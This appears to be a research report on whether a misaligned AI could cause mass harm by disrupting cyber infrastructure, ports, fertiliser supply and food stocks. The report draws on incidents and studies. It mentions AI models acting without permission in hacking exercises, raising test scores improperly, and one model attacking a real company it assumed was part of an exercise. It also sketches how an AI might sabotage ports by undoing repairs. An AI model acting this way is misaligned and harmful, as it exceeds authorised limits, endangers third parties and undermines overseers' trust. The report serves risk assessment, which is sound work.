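The biggest omission from AISI's ranges is active defenders, the people and software that watch for intruders in a well-protected company, cut off suspicious accounts and repair what the intruder has changed. A model is also not penalised for setting off an alert. The ranges are small and contain weaknesses for the model to find, and the model starts the attack already inside the network. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it is building harder ranges that include defences.

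Completing a simulated attack also falls well short of causing physical harm, and is evidence for only a small part of the chain of events from an AI's misbehaviour to mass harm. Real waterworks and ports have staff who can notice that something is wrong, and many sites can run at least some equipment by hand. An attacker who overcame these safeguards would still have disrupted only one site.

However, not every real organisation is well defended. The Claude models got into real companies with basic, well-known techniques, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had contacted by the end of July had not noticed. As far as Anthropic has disclosed, these companies did not run public utilities, so their lapses are not evidence of how well a power station protects its equipment. They do show that it is unsafe to assume someone is always watching for intrusions.

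### People are already using AI against infrastructure

The best evidence on how AI performs against real infrastructure comes from attacks by people using AI. On 19 August 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-written programs to target industrial controllers, small computers that operate equipment in the energy, water and farming industries. The agencies called this "an active threat" (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). They thought the hackers were probably studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. They also said AI had dramatically reduced the time and expertise needed to write such programs.

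The advisory came during a wave of attacks on US water systems, which officials have linked to Iran. Experts interviewed for *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) said AI was helping hackers understand specialised equipment that they might once have had to buy or study in manuals, but was not fundamentally changing how they break in. The attacks seem to have caused only limited disruption, such as changes in water pressure and precautionary advice to boil water. It is unclear how much AI contributed to the attacks.

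By late 2026, attackers were handing more of the work to AI. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning issued on 5 December, describes campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI, following an executive order, and does not mean that the tools are smarter than people. The tools automate an intrusion from the first survey of a target to the theft of its data. A person sets a goal, and the software plans the steps, carries them out and adjusts to the results, often against many targets at once.

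In the campaigns described so far, humans chose the targets and oversaw the work, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). These attacks are therefore examples of misuse rather than misalignment.

The success of the campaigns is also hard to judge. The FBI did not say which US agencies the hackers had targeted or who was responsible (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency says it has responded to "numerous" incidents, including at infrastructure organisations, but does not separate failed attempts from break-ins.

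In October, the security firm CrowdStrike linked a China-based group to attacks with one of these tools on more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries. The Hacker News reports that the group planted malicious software at nine of them, or fewer than 1 in 20. One campaign is only a rough guide, but even a low success rate could mean many successful attacks if the number of targets kept growing, since each extra automated attempt takes little effort. However, the FBI's warning is mainly about stolen data, not control of physical equipment.

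### What no AI is known to have done

No AI system is publicly known to have tried on its own initiative to disrupt a public service. Models that acted without permission were trying to finish a hacking exercise or raise a test score. People chose the targets when AI tools took part in attacks on infrastructure. Outside testing, AISI sees no clear sign of behaviour like that in its incident. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack.

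The absence of such a case is only weak evidence that one could not happen. The models that completed the industrial exercise or misbehaved in tests are all less than a year old, so there has been little time for rare behaviour to appear or for a model hiding its goals to act on them.

An accident would require much less. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was attacking was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and almost never questioned this. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The original runs had no such clues, and the model might have made the same mistake if the company with the similar name had supplied a city's water.

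## How much harm could disrupted ports, shipping and freight do?

Cyberattacks have closed container terminals for days, and in 2026 a war kept most ships out of the Strait of Hormuz for months. One of the cyberattacks cost up to $300 million, but none of them is known to have killed anyone. No misaligned AI took part in these events, so they are evidence only about how long a stoppage lasts, how people work around it and who goes without.

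### How goods get from a ship to a shop

Ports handle more than 80 per cent of world trade by volume, according to *Maritime Port Digitization and Systemic Cyber Risk*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. Ports increasingly depend on automated terminals and shared data.

To ship a container of medicine, an exporter books space on a ship, often through a freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport for other companies. At the port, the terminal's software records where the container is and works out when to load it, so that the ship stays balanced and the containers for the first stop are easy to reach. At the destination port, customs officers check an electronic declaration before they release the container. A haulier gets a time slot to collect it, and a warehouse sends the medicine on to pharmacies as they reorder.

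If the computers fail at any of these stages, the medicine can get stuck even if the ship, cranes and lorries all work. A large terminal holds thousands of similar-looking containers, and without the records its staff can't tell which one has the medicine.

Grain, crude oil and coal mostly travel loose, as bulk cargo. One ship may carry tens of thousands of tonnes of wheat for a handful of buyers, so staff have far less to track than with containers and can probably manage more easily with telephones and paper. But losing bulk cargo endangers life sooner, because people can wait months for new clothes or a car but not for food, and the lorries that deliver food need diesel. The division isn't perfect, because some food and medicine also travel in containers.

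### When the computers stopped

The most expensive case began on 27 June 2017, when a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Western governments blame Russian military intelligence. One victim was Maersk, a Danish company that was then the world's largest container shipper. It could not take new orders, and congestion built up at some of its 76 port terminals (Fortune, *Ransomware Attacks Halts Shipping Giant Maersk in Its Tracks*, 2017), but its ships kept sailing (SiliconANGLE, *Shipping giant Maesrk says NotPetya attack cost it up to $300M*).

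Some of the disruption came from Maersk's own response. The company shut down systems in three of its businesses to contain the program, and recovery took until 9 July, according to iTnews' *Maersk's NotPetya losses could hit $378 million* (2017), whose headline figure is in Australian dollars. Maersk later put the cost at $250 million to $300 million. Supply Chain Dive reports that Maersk's freight forwarder, Damco, suffered most and Maersk's terminals only marginally. Over two weeks Maersk lost business equal to about 70,000 standard twenty-foot containers, according to FreightWaves' *Maersk*. That was less than 3 per cent of what it carried in a quarter.

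Six years later, on the morning of 4 July 2023, ransomware stopped the system that ran five container terminals at Nagoya, one of Japan's largest ports. Attackers use ransomware to scramble an organisation's data and demand payment to restore it. The best account is *名古屋港のコンテナターミナルにおけるシステム障害を踏まえ緊急に実施すべき対応策について（案）*, a draft report from a committee at Japan's transport ministry (MLIT). All the terminals had reopened by the evening of 6 July, two and a half days after the failure. The stoppage delayed 37 ships and about 20,000 containers, and Toyota reportedly halted work at four sites.

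The repairs took several rounds. Engineers restored the servers by noon on the second day, but then found malicious software in the restored copies and spent the night removing it. The next morning, two programs that had to exchange data failed to connect. After the programs connected, staff still had to check the records against the containers in the yard.

Loading continued throughout because workers followed printed instructions. No ship was more than about a day late, and apparently none skipped Nagoya. The printed instructions helped less on the land side of the port, where lorries could not deliver or collect containers for about three days.

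In November of the same year, the port operator DP World detected an intruder in its Australian network and disconnected from the internet, which halted its terminals in four cities for three days. The company manages about 40 per cent of Australia's freight trade, according to DW's *DP World ports in Australia reopen after cyber attack* (2023). Verdict, citing the BBC, reports that deliveries to the major supermarkets continued as normal. After reopening, DP World had a backlog of about 25,000 containers and warned that a return to normal might take weeks. Insurance Journal's *Port Operator DP World Chips Away at Freight Backlog* (2023) notes that strikes were also slowing the work.

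| Event | Length of disruption | Scale | Recovery | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, 2017 | 12 days | 17 terminals; $250–300 million | About two weeks of lost business | MLIT, Supply Chain Dive |
| Nagoya, 2023 | 2.5 days | 5 terminals; about 20,000 containers | All terminals reopened within hours of each other | MLIT |
| DP World Australia, 2023 | 3 days | About 40 per cent of national freight trade | Backlog expected to last weeks | DW, Insurance Journal |

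The Maersk case is the most relevant to mass harm because a single program reached terminals in several countries at once through a weakness they shared. All 13 ransomware events listed for 2017 in Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Port Cyberattacks, 2011-2023* trace back to it. But the disruption stayed mostly within one company, and competitors could carry some of its cargo.

### When ships could not pass

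Some physical disruptions to shipping have lasted for months, far longer than any of these computer failures. Others were much shorter. In March 2021, the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground and closed the Suez Canal for six days. Hundreds of ships waited, and some went around Africa.

From late 2023, attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement made that detour routine. In May 2025, the tonnage of ships using the canal was still 70 per cent below its 2023 level, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The goods still arrived, but later and at greater cost. On longer routes each ship makes fewer voyages a year, so the same fleet can carry less. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) identifies this loss of capacity as one reason that container rates rose in 2024.

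The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran at the end of February 2026 was a harder test, because the Strait of Hormuz is the only sea route into or out of the Persian Gulf. Average traffic through the strait fell from 129 ships a day in February to 6 in March, according to Trans.info. From March to mid-September, traffic was 87 per cent below its average for 2024 and 2025, as 潘 (2026) reports in *全球海运贸易今年或“零增长”，罕见四条主要航道同时受阻*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

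Estimates of traffic through the Strait of Hormuz in the autumn differ widely. *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026) puts it at about 65 per cent below normal in mid-November, while *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts it at 94 per cent below its prewar level in early December. The December figure leaves out ships that had switched off the transponders that broadcast their position. The November figure includes them, but relies partly on American data that the British agency compiling it could not verify. The two figures therefore don't show that traffic collapsed again between November and December.

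Oil exports recovered faster than shipping as a whole. By October, Gulf oil exports were only 26 per cent below their pre-war level, although exports of refined products such as diesel were still down by about half. European diesel cost about 77 per cent more than before the war. Member governments of the International Energy Agency planned to make another 71 million barrels available from emergency stocks by the end of February 2027. Shipowners also adapted to the danger, and tanker traffic rose in November even as attacks on ships increased, according to gCaptain's *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase* (2026).

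Even this did not shrink world trade by sea. It reached 12.3 billion tonnes in 2025, and UNCTAD's *Global maritime trade set to stall in 2026 amid shipping disruptions* (2026) forecasts that it will stagnate in 2026. Container trade should still grow by 3.3 per cent, although the price of shipping a container at short notice more than doubled between January and August.

### Who paid for it

Poor countries that import their food and fuel had the least protection. UNCTAD's *Shipping fuel shocks could hit consumer prices in vulnerable economies* (2026) models a scenario in which ship fuel costs 70 to 80 per cent more than usual until the end of 2027. Consumer prices rise by 0.19 per cent worldwide and by nearly twice as much, 0.35 per cent, in the least developed countries.

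Those small percentages cover only the cost of ship fuel. UNCTAD's *Hormuz reopening may calm markets, but vulnerable economies face lasting consequences* looks at food and energy prices more broadly and finds 61 vulnerable economies exposed to shocks in both oil and cereal imports. Yemen's net cereal imports average 10.8 per cent of GDP. UNCTAD also links a 5 per cent rise in the real price of food to a higher risk of wasting, a dangerous form of malnutrition in which a child weighs too little for their height. The risk is greatest for poor children and those in landless rural families.

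Disrupted shipping could therefore kill people even if shops stay stocked. These deaths are hard to count because hospitals don't record shipping delays as a cause of child malnutrition. They would also come slowly, and aid or cash payments could prevent many of them. But UNCTAD notes that aid is falling and that many of these governments are already struggling with debt.

### Would the same protections hold in a wider failure?

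Rerouting did the most to keep goods moving when one company's terminals closed or one canal became dangerous. It works only while other ports and routes are open and have room. In 2026, conflict and climate put four major shipping routes under pressure at once, and 潘 reports UNCTAD's view that this weakened the alternatives. A failure at many ports would be worse, because ships that can take a longer route still need a port where they can unload.

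Working on paper is less of a safeguard than Nagoya's experience might suggest. The ministry's committee credits the port's ability to do so to staff who had done the job before it computerised, and those workers will eventually retire. Some of those involved also thought it unrealistic to plan on doing everything by hand. Smaller ports may find manual work easier. When a cyberattack hit North Carolina's ports in August 2026, employees processed cargo by hand, and CyberScoop reports that the ports were back on a normal schedule by the end of the week.

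Stocks kept the public from noticing the shorter stoppages. Australia's supermarkets could get through three days with 40 per cent of freight disrupted, but that is little evidence that they could get through three months. The Hormuz closure shows that reserves can cushion a much longer shock when governments have built them up, as they have with oil, but few countries hold comparable reserves of everything that arrives in a container.

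Most important, the computer failures were short, and longer closures take longer to recover from. Suppose a port normally handles 1,000 containers a day and can handle at most 1,200. If it closes for three days and cargo keeps arriving as usual, 3,000 containers pile up. After reopening, the port can reduce the backlog by only 200 containers a day, so clearing it takes 15 days. After a 30-day closure, it would take 150 days. These numbers are invented, and in practice exporters would stop sending cargo to a closed port, but the example illustrates how a month-long closure could disrupt deliveries for half a year.

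If many ports failed at once, each would also take longer to recover. Nagoya's operators called in the companies that built and maintained their system within an hour of noticing the fault. If dozens of ports needed the same few specialists, most would have to wait. A misaligned AI might also interfere with the repairs, a problem no port has yet faced, so the recovery times in the table may be too optimistic.

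### A supply chain without electricity

The power stayed on in all these cases. *Blackout and supply chains* (Ivanov, 2022) uses a computer simulation to study the effects of a blackout. The simulated company makes one everyday product and sends it from a factory through two central warehouses and two regional ones to 50 customers, who reorder once a week. Blackouts last 5, 10 or 15 days at each stage. In some runs they hit every stage at once. In others they start at the regional warehouses and move back towards the factory, with each blackout beginning the day after the last one ends. Some runs also include panic buying, modelled as a 200 per cent surge in demand.

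The main measure is the share of orders that the regional warehouses can fill from stock, which is normally 100 per cent. A five-day blackout at only the regional warehouses reduced this share to 98 per cent. In the worst run, with 15-day blackouts one after another and panic buying, it fell to 81 per cent.

When 15-day blackouts hit all the stages at once, again with panic buying, the figure was 92.6 per cent. Ivanov concludes that sequential blackouts do more damage than simultaneous ones, but much of the difference probably comes from duration, because the sequence left some part of the chain without power for 45 days rather than 15.

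Panic buying reduced availability in most of the runs, though it sometimes raised the company's profits. In one run, profit rose by 3.1 per cent while more than a sixth of orders could not be filled from stock. A company's accounts can therefore be a poor guide to how much a shortage harms its customers.

Ivanov measured the 81 per cent fill rate at the end of a simulated year, most of which had normal power, so it doesn't show how empty the shelves were in the worst weeks. The model also assumes that customers can wait for late deliveries, which is reasonable for soap but not for insulin, and that the power returns on schedule. Ivanov points out that recovery from a blackout can't begin until the power returns, whereas companies can adapt to a pandemic while it continues. The simulation supports the idea that the length of a disruption matters more than the initial shock, but it can't be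 used to estimate deaths.

### How often do attacks on ports succeed?

In November 2026, several US ports reported a surge in attempted cyberattacks. The Port of Corpus Christi in Texas, the country's largest oil export hub, said it faced "hundreds if not thousands" a day, according to The Hill, as quoted in Slashdot's *America's Shipping Ports Now Face Thousands of Cyberattacks Each Day* (2026). The Port of Los Angeles said it had stopped 120 million in August.

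The huge gap between those figures suggests the two ports count different things. Automated tools can try many passwords a minute, and a port might record each try as an attack or all of them as one. The number of maritime cyber incidents that the US Coast Guard responded to is a better guide to real trouble. It rose from 36 in 2024 to 42 in 2025, according to Matthews in *Cyber Attacks Bombard US Ports With 'Thousands' of Hacks*. Some organisations may not report incidents, so the true number could be higher.

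Most of the known incidents did not stop any cargo. In one, attackers took over nine employees' accounts and used them to send fraudulent emails. In August 2026, investigators boarded two tankers bound for Texas after signs that someone had broken into the ships' networks. They reported no physical damage or danger to the crews. Maersk disclosed an incident in November in which intruders stole data but did not affect its shipping.

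Stopping a port takes more than breaking into its systems, and keeping it closed means defeating the people trying to reopen it. The head of the Port of Los Angeles says that attackers only have to "get it right one time", but that is true only of getting in. AI could still make shutdowns more likely. The Port of Virginia calls the threat "more acute because of the rise of AI", although the FBI has not linked the attacks on ports to ARTEX, an AI hacking tool that it warned about in November. If serious attempts increase faster than defences improve, several ports could fail in the same week by chance.

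### From costly disruption to mass death

Ordinary criminals have already disrupted ports and shipping companies for several days. An AI that did the same could easily cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and far more if the attack spread as widely as NotPetya.

Mass death would require a failure that lasted for months and cut off food, fuel or medicine faster than people could find other supplies. The Hormuz closure comes closest, but it was caused by a war. Ships stayed away because crews and insurers feared missiles, and repairing computers could not have removed that threat. It would be hard to keep a port shut for that long through software alone, since workers could still unload the most urgent cargo slowly by hand. An AI would probably have to disable many ports at once and keep undoing the repairs, or the disruption would have to coincide with a long power outage.

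Deaths in the hundreds or thousands are easier to imagine than deaths in the millions. A few months of expensive food and fuel could cause deaths on that smaller scale in countries that import both, even if most of the world's cargo kept moving. Lost fertiliser shipments could add to the death toll by shrinking the next harvest.

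## What would a loss of fertiliser do to harvests?

Fertiliser replaces the nutrients that each harvest takes out of the soil. Crops need three of them in large amounts. They use nitrogen to make proteins and the green pigment that captures sunlight, phosphorus to store and move energy, and potassium to regulate water. A plant short of any one of these grows poorly, even if it has plenty of the other two.

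Air is mostly nitrogen, but most crops can't use it in that form. Manufacturers combine it with hydrogen, usually from natural gas, to make ammonia, the basis of almost all synthetic nitrogen fertiliser. A gas shortage can therefore cause a fertiliser shortage. Phosphorus and potassium, the other main nutrients in fertiliser, come mostly from mines.

Vaclav Smil, who studies energy and food, estimated that synthetic nitrogen fertiliser fed about 40 per cent of the people alive around 2000. In 2008 Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues put the figure at 48 per cent. These estimates depend on what people eat now, and much maize and soybean goes to livestock, so nearly half of humanity would not necessarily starve without the fertiliser.

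Most countries depend on a few suppliers for their fertiliser. Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes (2026) report in *When an entire country loses access to fertiliser* that five countries supply more than 60 per cent of the world's fertiliser nutrients, and that over 80 per cent of countries import at least three-quarters of what they use.

### A delayed and uneven loss

A fertiliser shortage reduces the food supply months later, at harvest. Sri Lankan farmers sow their main rice crop in September and harvest it by March, according to Global Press Journal, so a shortage in the autumn means less rice the following spring. This delay gives governments months to find other fertiliser or buy grain. But crops need nutrients at particular stages of growth, and fertiliser that arrives after those stages is too late to save the harvest.

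Nutrients already in the soil also limit losses in the first season. Phosphorus and potassium from earlier years can last for several harvests, and decaying plant matter releases some nitrogen. Each unfertilised crop depletes these reserves further, so a second year without fertiliser usually reduces harvests more than the first.

Large cuts in nitrogen fertiliser reduce harvests disproportionately more than small ones. Agronomists often describe a crop's response to nitrogen with a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. Suppose a field yields 4 + 0.05N − 0.000125N² tonnes of wheat per hectare, where N is the nitrogen applied in kilograms per hectare. These numbers are invented, but the shape is typical. With 200 kilograms, the field yields 9 tonnes. A 25 per cent cut, to 150 kilograms, lowers the yield to about 8.7 tonnes, a loss of 3.5 per cent. With no nitrogen, the yield falls to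 4 tonnes, a loss of 56 per cent, which is 16 times the loss from the 25 per cent cut.

A poorer farmer on the same curve who uses only 50 kilograms would lose about 8 per cent of the harvest from a 25 per cent cut, because the curve is steeper at that level. The world would lose least if the heaviest users cut back first. But high prices tend to make the lightest users cut back first, because they are often the farmers who can't pay.

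Ghose and colleagues find a similar pattern with a model of Sri Lanka's economy. When they cut the fertiliser supply by 36 per cent, yields fall by 4.7 per cent for rice, 5.7 per cent for potatoes and 8.5 per cent for maize. When Sri Lanka stopped nearly all its fertiliser imports in 2021, its loss of rice was several times larger than in the model.

### Sri Lanka's import ban

On 6 May 2021, with almost no warning, Sri Lanka banned imports of chemical fertiliser. The government said it was protecting public health and the environment, but it was also running out of foreign currency, and fertiliser cost it about $400 million a year. The country had imported more than 95 per cent of its fertiliser, and within four months those imports fell by more than 99 per cent.

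Sri Lanka banned imports of chemical fertiliser in 2021. Rice yields in the main growing season fell by about 25 per cent after allowing for the weather, according to Ghose and colleagues. An earlier version of their study, *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare* (2023), put the fall at 32 per cent. The government lifted the ban in November 2021, after farmers had sown the crop.

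Organic fertiliser could not fill the gap. *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* (Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues, 2025) added up the country's compost, manure, straw and treated sewage, and found too little nitrogen for the rice crop alone, even with several years of investment. Bulk is part of the problem, because a farmer needs about 2.4 tonnes of good compost to match the nitrogen in 100 kilograms of urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser.

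The ban also covered pesticides, so the case does not show the effect of losing fertiliser alone. Drechsel and colleagues cite a survey of 483 farmers in which 73 to 81 per cent reported more trouble with insects, disease and weeds. Nobody has worked out how much of the lost harvest was due to the lack of fertiliser and how much to the lack of pesticides. On the other hand, some farmers probably had fertiliser left over from before the ban, so a longer ban might have done more damage.

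The shortage continued after Sri Lanka lifted the ban. The country had so little foreign currency that neither the government nor private firms could provide the bank guarantees needed to import fertiliser. Supplies improved only slowly in 2023, after the International Monetary Fund approved a $3 billion loan. Crops suffer equally whether fertiliser is banned or the country cannot pay for it, but more money would help only in the second case.

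The burden fell mostly on farmers. Ghose and colleagues estimate that the ban cost the average person the equivalent of 7.3 per cent of their income. Farmers lost about 19.5 per cent, while workers who could move to other industries lost only 0.7 per cent. The average is uncertain, since the 2023 version of the study gave a figure of 1.5 per cent.

Sri Lanka replaced some of the missing rice with imports, which rose from 15,770 tonnes in 2020 to 147,091 tonnes in 2021, with more than 90 per cent of the 2021 total arriving in the last two months of the year, Global Press Journal reports. Sri Lanka's experience does not apply directly to a global shortage, mainly because importers would be competing for whatever was left if harvests failed everywhere.

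### Two worldwide price shocks

Fertiliser prices rose by more than 100 per cent in 2021 and 55 per cent in 2022, when Russia and Belarus, two of the largest suppliers, had trouble exporting. These figures come from a World Bank article reprinted by Caithness Business as *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies* (2026). Farmers responded by using less fertiliser, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization attributes to both availability and affordability. It found that use had recovered by the 2024/25 season. World cereal production reached a record in 2025.

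The 2026 war on Iran caused a larger physical disruption. About a third of the fertiliser that travels by sea normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz. At the end of October, Rahman (2026) reported that the region's exports had fallen by 70 per cent, in *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies*. Syngenta's *Global Food Supplies Ample, but Risks Growing* cites FAO figures showing that world fertiliser trade fell by 20 to 25 per cent early in the year. Ghose and colleagues therefore probably modelled too severe a cut, since their 36 per cent came from the top of analysts' estimates.

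Urea prices roughly doubled by April, while the price of diammonium phosphate, a common phosphorus fertiliser, rose by about 35 per cent, according to an analysis published by the OPEC Fund. Governments can make such a shock worse. Food Security Portal's *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks* explains that when an exporting country restricts exports to protect its own farmers, it further reduces supply on the world market. Subsidies in importing countries keep farmers buying, which pushes up the price for everyone else.

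Yet by September, nitrogen prices were returning to their pre-war levels even though the strait was still largely closed, according to *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026), an analysis from the food policy research institute IFPRI. Phosphate remained scarce and expensive because producers were short of the sulphur needed to make it. Phosphorus reserves in the soil make such a shortage easier to survive for a season or two.

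In April, FAO (2026) warned that a long closure could turn into a global food catastrophe, but in November it forecast world cereal production of 2,999 million tonnes for 2026, the second-highest total on record. The latest forecast is 1.7 per cent below the previous year's output, according to *联合国粮农组织：11月全球食品价格指数环比下降1.3%* (李, 2026), a Chinese news report on FAO's December figures. Fertiliser does not explain all of this small decline. FAO attributes the fall in rice production mainly to poor profits for growers and bad weather, and weather also reduced maize yields in the EU and the United States.

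FAO's chief economist had listed Egypt among the most vulnerable countries, along with Sri Lanka, Bangladesh and India, according to ReliefWeb, but 李 reports that Egypt's wheat harvest was good enough for it to import less. World food prices in November were 5.4 per cent higher than a year earlier but 17.6 per cent below their peak in March 2022.

It is too early to conclude that the world has absorbed the shock. Farmers in the northern hemisphere had already sown their winter wheat when the war began, and some had probably bought their fertiliser. In December, FAO said that high fertiliser and fuel costs were affecting farmers' decisions about planting wheat for harvest in 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Clock Is Ticking* also predicts that farmers' choices will affect food production through 2027.

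### If the electricity failed as well

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known estimate for a much larger loss. It models global catastrophic infrastructure loss, the research term for much of the world losing electricity and industry for months or longer. The study lists coordinated cyberattacks as one possible cause, along with solar storms, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere and an extreme pandemic. It assumes the power failure happens and does not estimate how likely it is.

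The researchers divided the world's farmland into small cells and collected data on each cell's yields of maize, rice, soybean and wheat, which together provide 57 per cent of the calories people eat. They fitted a statistical model that predicts yield from nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil, using 80 per cent of the data to fit the model and the rest to check it. They then changed the inputs to match what farmers would have after the catastrophe and compared the predicted yields with actual yields from around 2010.

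In the first year, farmers' remaining stocks provide about 12 per cent of the usual synthetic nitrogen, roughly 10 per cent of the usual pesticides and enough fuel to run their machinery. They have no powered irrigation, and manure is scarce because people have slaughtered most of their livestock for food. From the second year, the synthetic fertiliser, pesticides and fuel are gone, and farmers rely on draft animals and their manure.

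| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybean | 15% | 42% |

Losses would be largest where farming is most industrial. Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75 per cent of their yields, while Africa would lose about 26 per cent on average. Soybeans would do relatively well in the first year, partly because bacteria in their roots supply them with nitrogen from the air, but they would do much worse once farm machinery stopped.

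These figures combine the loss of fertiliser with the loss of irrigation, pesticides and eventually machinery. The study also tries to separate the effects. With everything else held constant, cutting nitrogen from the highest level to none reduces the predicted wheat yield by 45 per cent. For rice, the main food of much of Asia, the paper gives both 45 and 18 per cent in the same paragraph, so its estimate is unclear.

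The estimated losses could be too low. The researchers had no worldwide data on seed supplies or crop varieties, and many farmers buy new seed each year from companies that would also have stopped working. An earlier estimate, based on yields before industrial farming, was a 60 per cent loss. Some of the model's predictions are also doubtful, including that rice yields would rise by more than 10 per cent without pesticides. In the model, each extra kilogram of nitrogen raises yields by the same percentage, whereas in real fields the benefit shrinks as farmers add more. The model is therefore more reliable for a near-total loss of fertiliser than for a moderate one.

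### How bad would a shortage have to be?

Cereal stocks could make up for lost harvests, but how long they lasted would depend on the size of the loss. FAO's forecasts imply that the world will hold about 970 million tonnes of cereals in stock at the end of the 2026/27 season. If every cereal harvest fell by 8 per cent, near the top of the range in the 36 per cent scenario, the world would lose roughly 240 million tonnes, equal to a quarter of those stocks. If harvests everywhere fell by 25 per cent, as Sri Lanka's rice yields did, the loss would be roughly 750 million tonnes, and a second such year would exhaust the stocks unless people or livestock ate much less. In practice the stocks would help less than these figures suggest, because they are unevenly spread and governments might refuse to share them.

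Farmers and governments could limit the food shortage by saving fertiliser for staple crops, planting more soybeans and giving people grain that would otherwise feed animals. Ghose and colleagues find that changes in wages and crop prices reduce the loss of production by 39 per cent for rice and 35 per cent for maize, compared with a calculation that ignores them. Farm wages fall, so growers can afford more labour, and higher crop prices make the extra work worthwhile.

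That adjustment protects the harvest partly by making food more expensive, which makes it harder to buy for people who were already struggling. In the 36 per cent scenario, Sri Lanka's farm prices rise by about 6 per cent. If shop prices rose by as much, the increase would exceed the level at which UNCTAD expects more child malnutrition. Even in 2026, with ample world supplies, FAO expected cereal use per person to fall by 0.4 per cent in poor countries that depend on imported food. A single bad season could kill people in those countries even if the world as a whole had plenty of food.

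To cause harm on a larger scale, a misaligned AI would probably have to keep fertiliser scarce in several major producing countries for more than one growing season. A short interruption would leave time to catch up before planting, and the Hormuz closure suggests the world can get through at least one harvest with a large part of the fertiliser trade disrupted. Fertiliser factories, like ports, would also be hard to keep shut through software alone. A worldwide power failure could stop production without any attack on the fertiliser industry, but it would cause hunger long before the next harvest.

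## How long could people be fed if power, transport and trade failed?

Most of the food that people will eat over the next few months already exists. The largest part is grain, which farmers, traders and governments keep in silos and warehouses. Food companies and wholesalers hold flour, cooking oil, and tinned and frozen goods. Supermarkets stock only a few days' sales of many products, because they reorder constantly and storage costs money. Many homes in rich countries have a week or two of food, while poorer families may buy their food day by day.

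The largest of these stocks need the most processing before people can eat them. Unlike tinned food at home, wheat in a silo has to go through a mill, a bakery and a shop before anyone eats it as bread. Much of the food closer to consumers has to be kept cold. About 70 per cent of American food is refrigerated at some point on its journey, according to Modern Farmer's *Is Your Refrigerator Running?* (2014). Without refrigeration, meat and dairy products become unsafe within about two hours, and many fruits and vegetables last only a day or two. In a blackout, people would therefore lose a large part of the food in shops and homes before they could eat it.

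### How long would the world's grain last?

The November forecast in FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) puts world cereal stocks at the end of the 2026/27 season at 32.4 per cent of a year's use. If every harvest stopped and cereal use continued at the normal rate, those stocks would last about 118 days (0.324 × 365). FAO raised its stocks forecast to 979.9 million tonnes in December, according to Prime's Russian news report *ФАО вновь повысила прогноз запасов зерновых на конец сезона* (2026), but the increase adds less than a day.

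This is a large reserve by recent standards. Early in 2026, FAO expected the ratio for the previous season to be the highest since 2001, and the new figure is slightly higher. A crisis in a leaner year would start with a smaller reserve.

People could make the grain last longer than 118 days because they eat only some of it. FAO expected the world to use 1,574 million tonnes of coarse grains, such as maize and barley, in 2025/26. It expected people to eat only 234 million tonnes of that and animals to eat 927 million tonnes, with the rest going to other uses, such as making ethanol.

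Suppose governments kept all the grain for people, and everyone lived on grain alone. Each person would need about 0.62 kilograms a day to get 2,100 kilocalories, roughly what aid agencies plan for in emergencies. The world's 8.3 billion people would eat about 5.1 million tonnes a day, so 980 million tonnes would last a little over six months. That might be long enough to reach another harvest, but this estimate doesn't account for waste or the grain that farmers must save as seed.

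No one can share out the world's grain that evenly. If two countries of equal size have 206 and 30 days of grain, they average 118 days, but the second runs out in a month if trade stops. Recent increases in stocks have been concentrated in a few places, including China and India, according to AgroSpectrum India. FAO attributes much of this season's rise to wheat building up in Russia and Ukraine because of trouble exporting it. That wheat counts towards the world's reserves even though buyers elsewhere are struggling to get it.

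The major exporters have thinner reserves. FAO put their stocks of coarse grains at 12.9 per cent of what they use and export in a year, or about 47 days' worth. Rice stocks are larger, at about 141 days of use, but FAO expects them to fall this season because consumption will exceed the harvest.

If trade stopped, most countries would still have some grain, since only about a sixth of the cereals used each year cross a border. Countries that import most of their food and cities far from farms would be in the most danger. Even where grain is nearby, people would need a way to move, mill and cook it.

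### When food companies' computers failed

Cyberattacks on food companies in 2025 emptied some shelves without causing widespread hunger. In June, United Natural Foods, an American wholesaler that supplies Whole Foods and many smaller grocers, found intruders in its network and shut its systems down. It made some deliveries using manual workarounds, and some shops bought from other suppliers. The company restored its main ordering systems in about three weeks and estimated it lost $350 to $400 million in sales.

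Two British retailers had similar trouble that spring. Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders for about six weeks. It also took some food systems offline, which left gaps on the shelves, and handling stock manually led to more waste. It expected the attack to cost about £300 million in profit before insurance. The Co-op, a supermarket chain, shut down part of its network at the end of April and had shortages for several weeks. The shortages mattered most on some Scottish islands, where the Co-op is the main food shop, and the company prioritised deliveries to the most remote shops.

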